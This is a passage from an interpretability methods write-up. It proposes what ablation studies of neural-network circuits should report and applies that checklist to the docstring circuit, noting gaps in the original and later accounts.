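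Researchers are unlikely to agree on one definition, so papers should report enough for readers to apply their own. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices: the size of the components, whether the test replaces components or connections, the replacement value, the token positions, the direction of the test, and whether the tester ablates the circuit or its complement. They treat the metric as a further choice. To judge constant support, readers need a few more details, mainly about the reference prompts and the components left running.

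A tester can either run a normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run a corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's outputs from a normal run. Restoring is a weaker test of whether the circuit works alone, because each head's saved output comes from a run with the whole model intact and so already includes the effects of any support the head received.

A tester who resamples should report whether all the values came from one prompt. *Causal scrubbing* treats joint and separate sampling as reasonable tests of slightly different claims. In the example with the extra token, values from a single prompt contain matching position codes, but if the tester drew each position's values separately, the codes at positions 3 and 4 would match only half the time.

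The table below applies such a form to the docstring circuit. "Blank" marks information that the original write-up doesn't provide.

| What to report | Docstring circuit |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A Python function definition followed by a docstring that ends at the third "param", with extra names so that counting lines gives the wrong answer |
| Metric | Share of prompts on which the model chooses the right argument |
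| Circuit | Heads 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6 |
| Token positions | All positions in the final test. Blank for some heads in the description of the circuit |
| Components or connections | Whole heads |
| Direction | Unclear |
| Reference distribution | Corrupted prompts. Blank: whether all of them kept the docstring's fixed words |
| How the averages were taken | Not applicable, since the test used resampled values |
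| Left running | Everything except the attention heads (the model has no MLPs) |
| Result with resampled values | 42%, compared with 17% for chance and 56% for the full model |
| Result with a second replacement value | Blank |
| Supporting components | 0.2 marks names that follow "param". 0.4 indicates which line is more recent. Head 1.4 uses both |
| Effect of losing each supporting component | Blank for a direct comparison of zeros and averages |

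The direction of the test is unclear because the accounts differ. Heimersheim and Janiak's scores appear to come from keeping the eight heads and resampling the rest, but Miller and colleagues list the test as one that restores the circuit's normal outputs in a corrupted run. If Miller and colleagues are right, we can infer even less from the 42% about whether the eight heads can work without support from the other heads.

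Heimersheim and Janiak's write-up leaves out some token positions. The code for this circuit in auto_circuit follows its developer's reading of the write-up, and where positions are missing, it includes every position from the first relevant argument to the final "param". Tests that use this code therefore partly test a reasonable guess, not only what Heimersheim and Janiak claimed.

Miller and colleagues' re-test provides some of the missing results by comparing averages with resampled values, but for connections instead of whole heads. The most useful way to fill the blank row on a second replacement value would be to test whole heads with zeros and with averages at each position. The test would cover all eight heads, then the six that remain when 0.2 and 0.4 are moved outside the circuit. If those six did well with averages but failed with zeros, the result would fit the claim that 0.2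 and 0.4 supply constant information, though the tester would still need the controls for damage.

Listing the supporting components separately, with what each head supplies, also means readers don't have to agree on whether heads 0.2 and 0.4 belong to the circuit. Those who want a circuit that works from scratch can count all eight heads, and those who take the docstring's format as given can count six.
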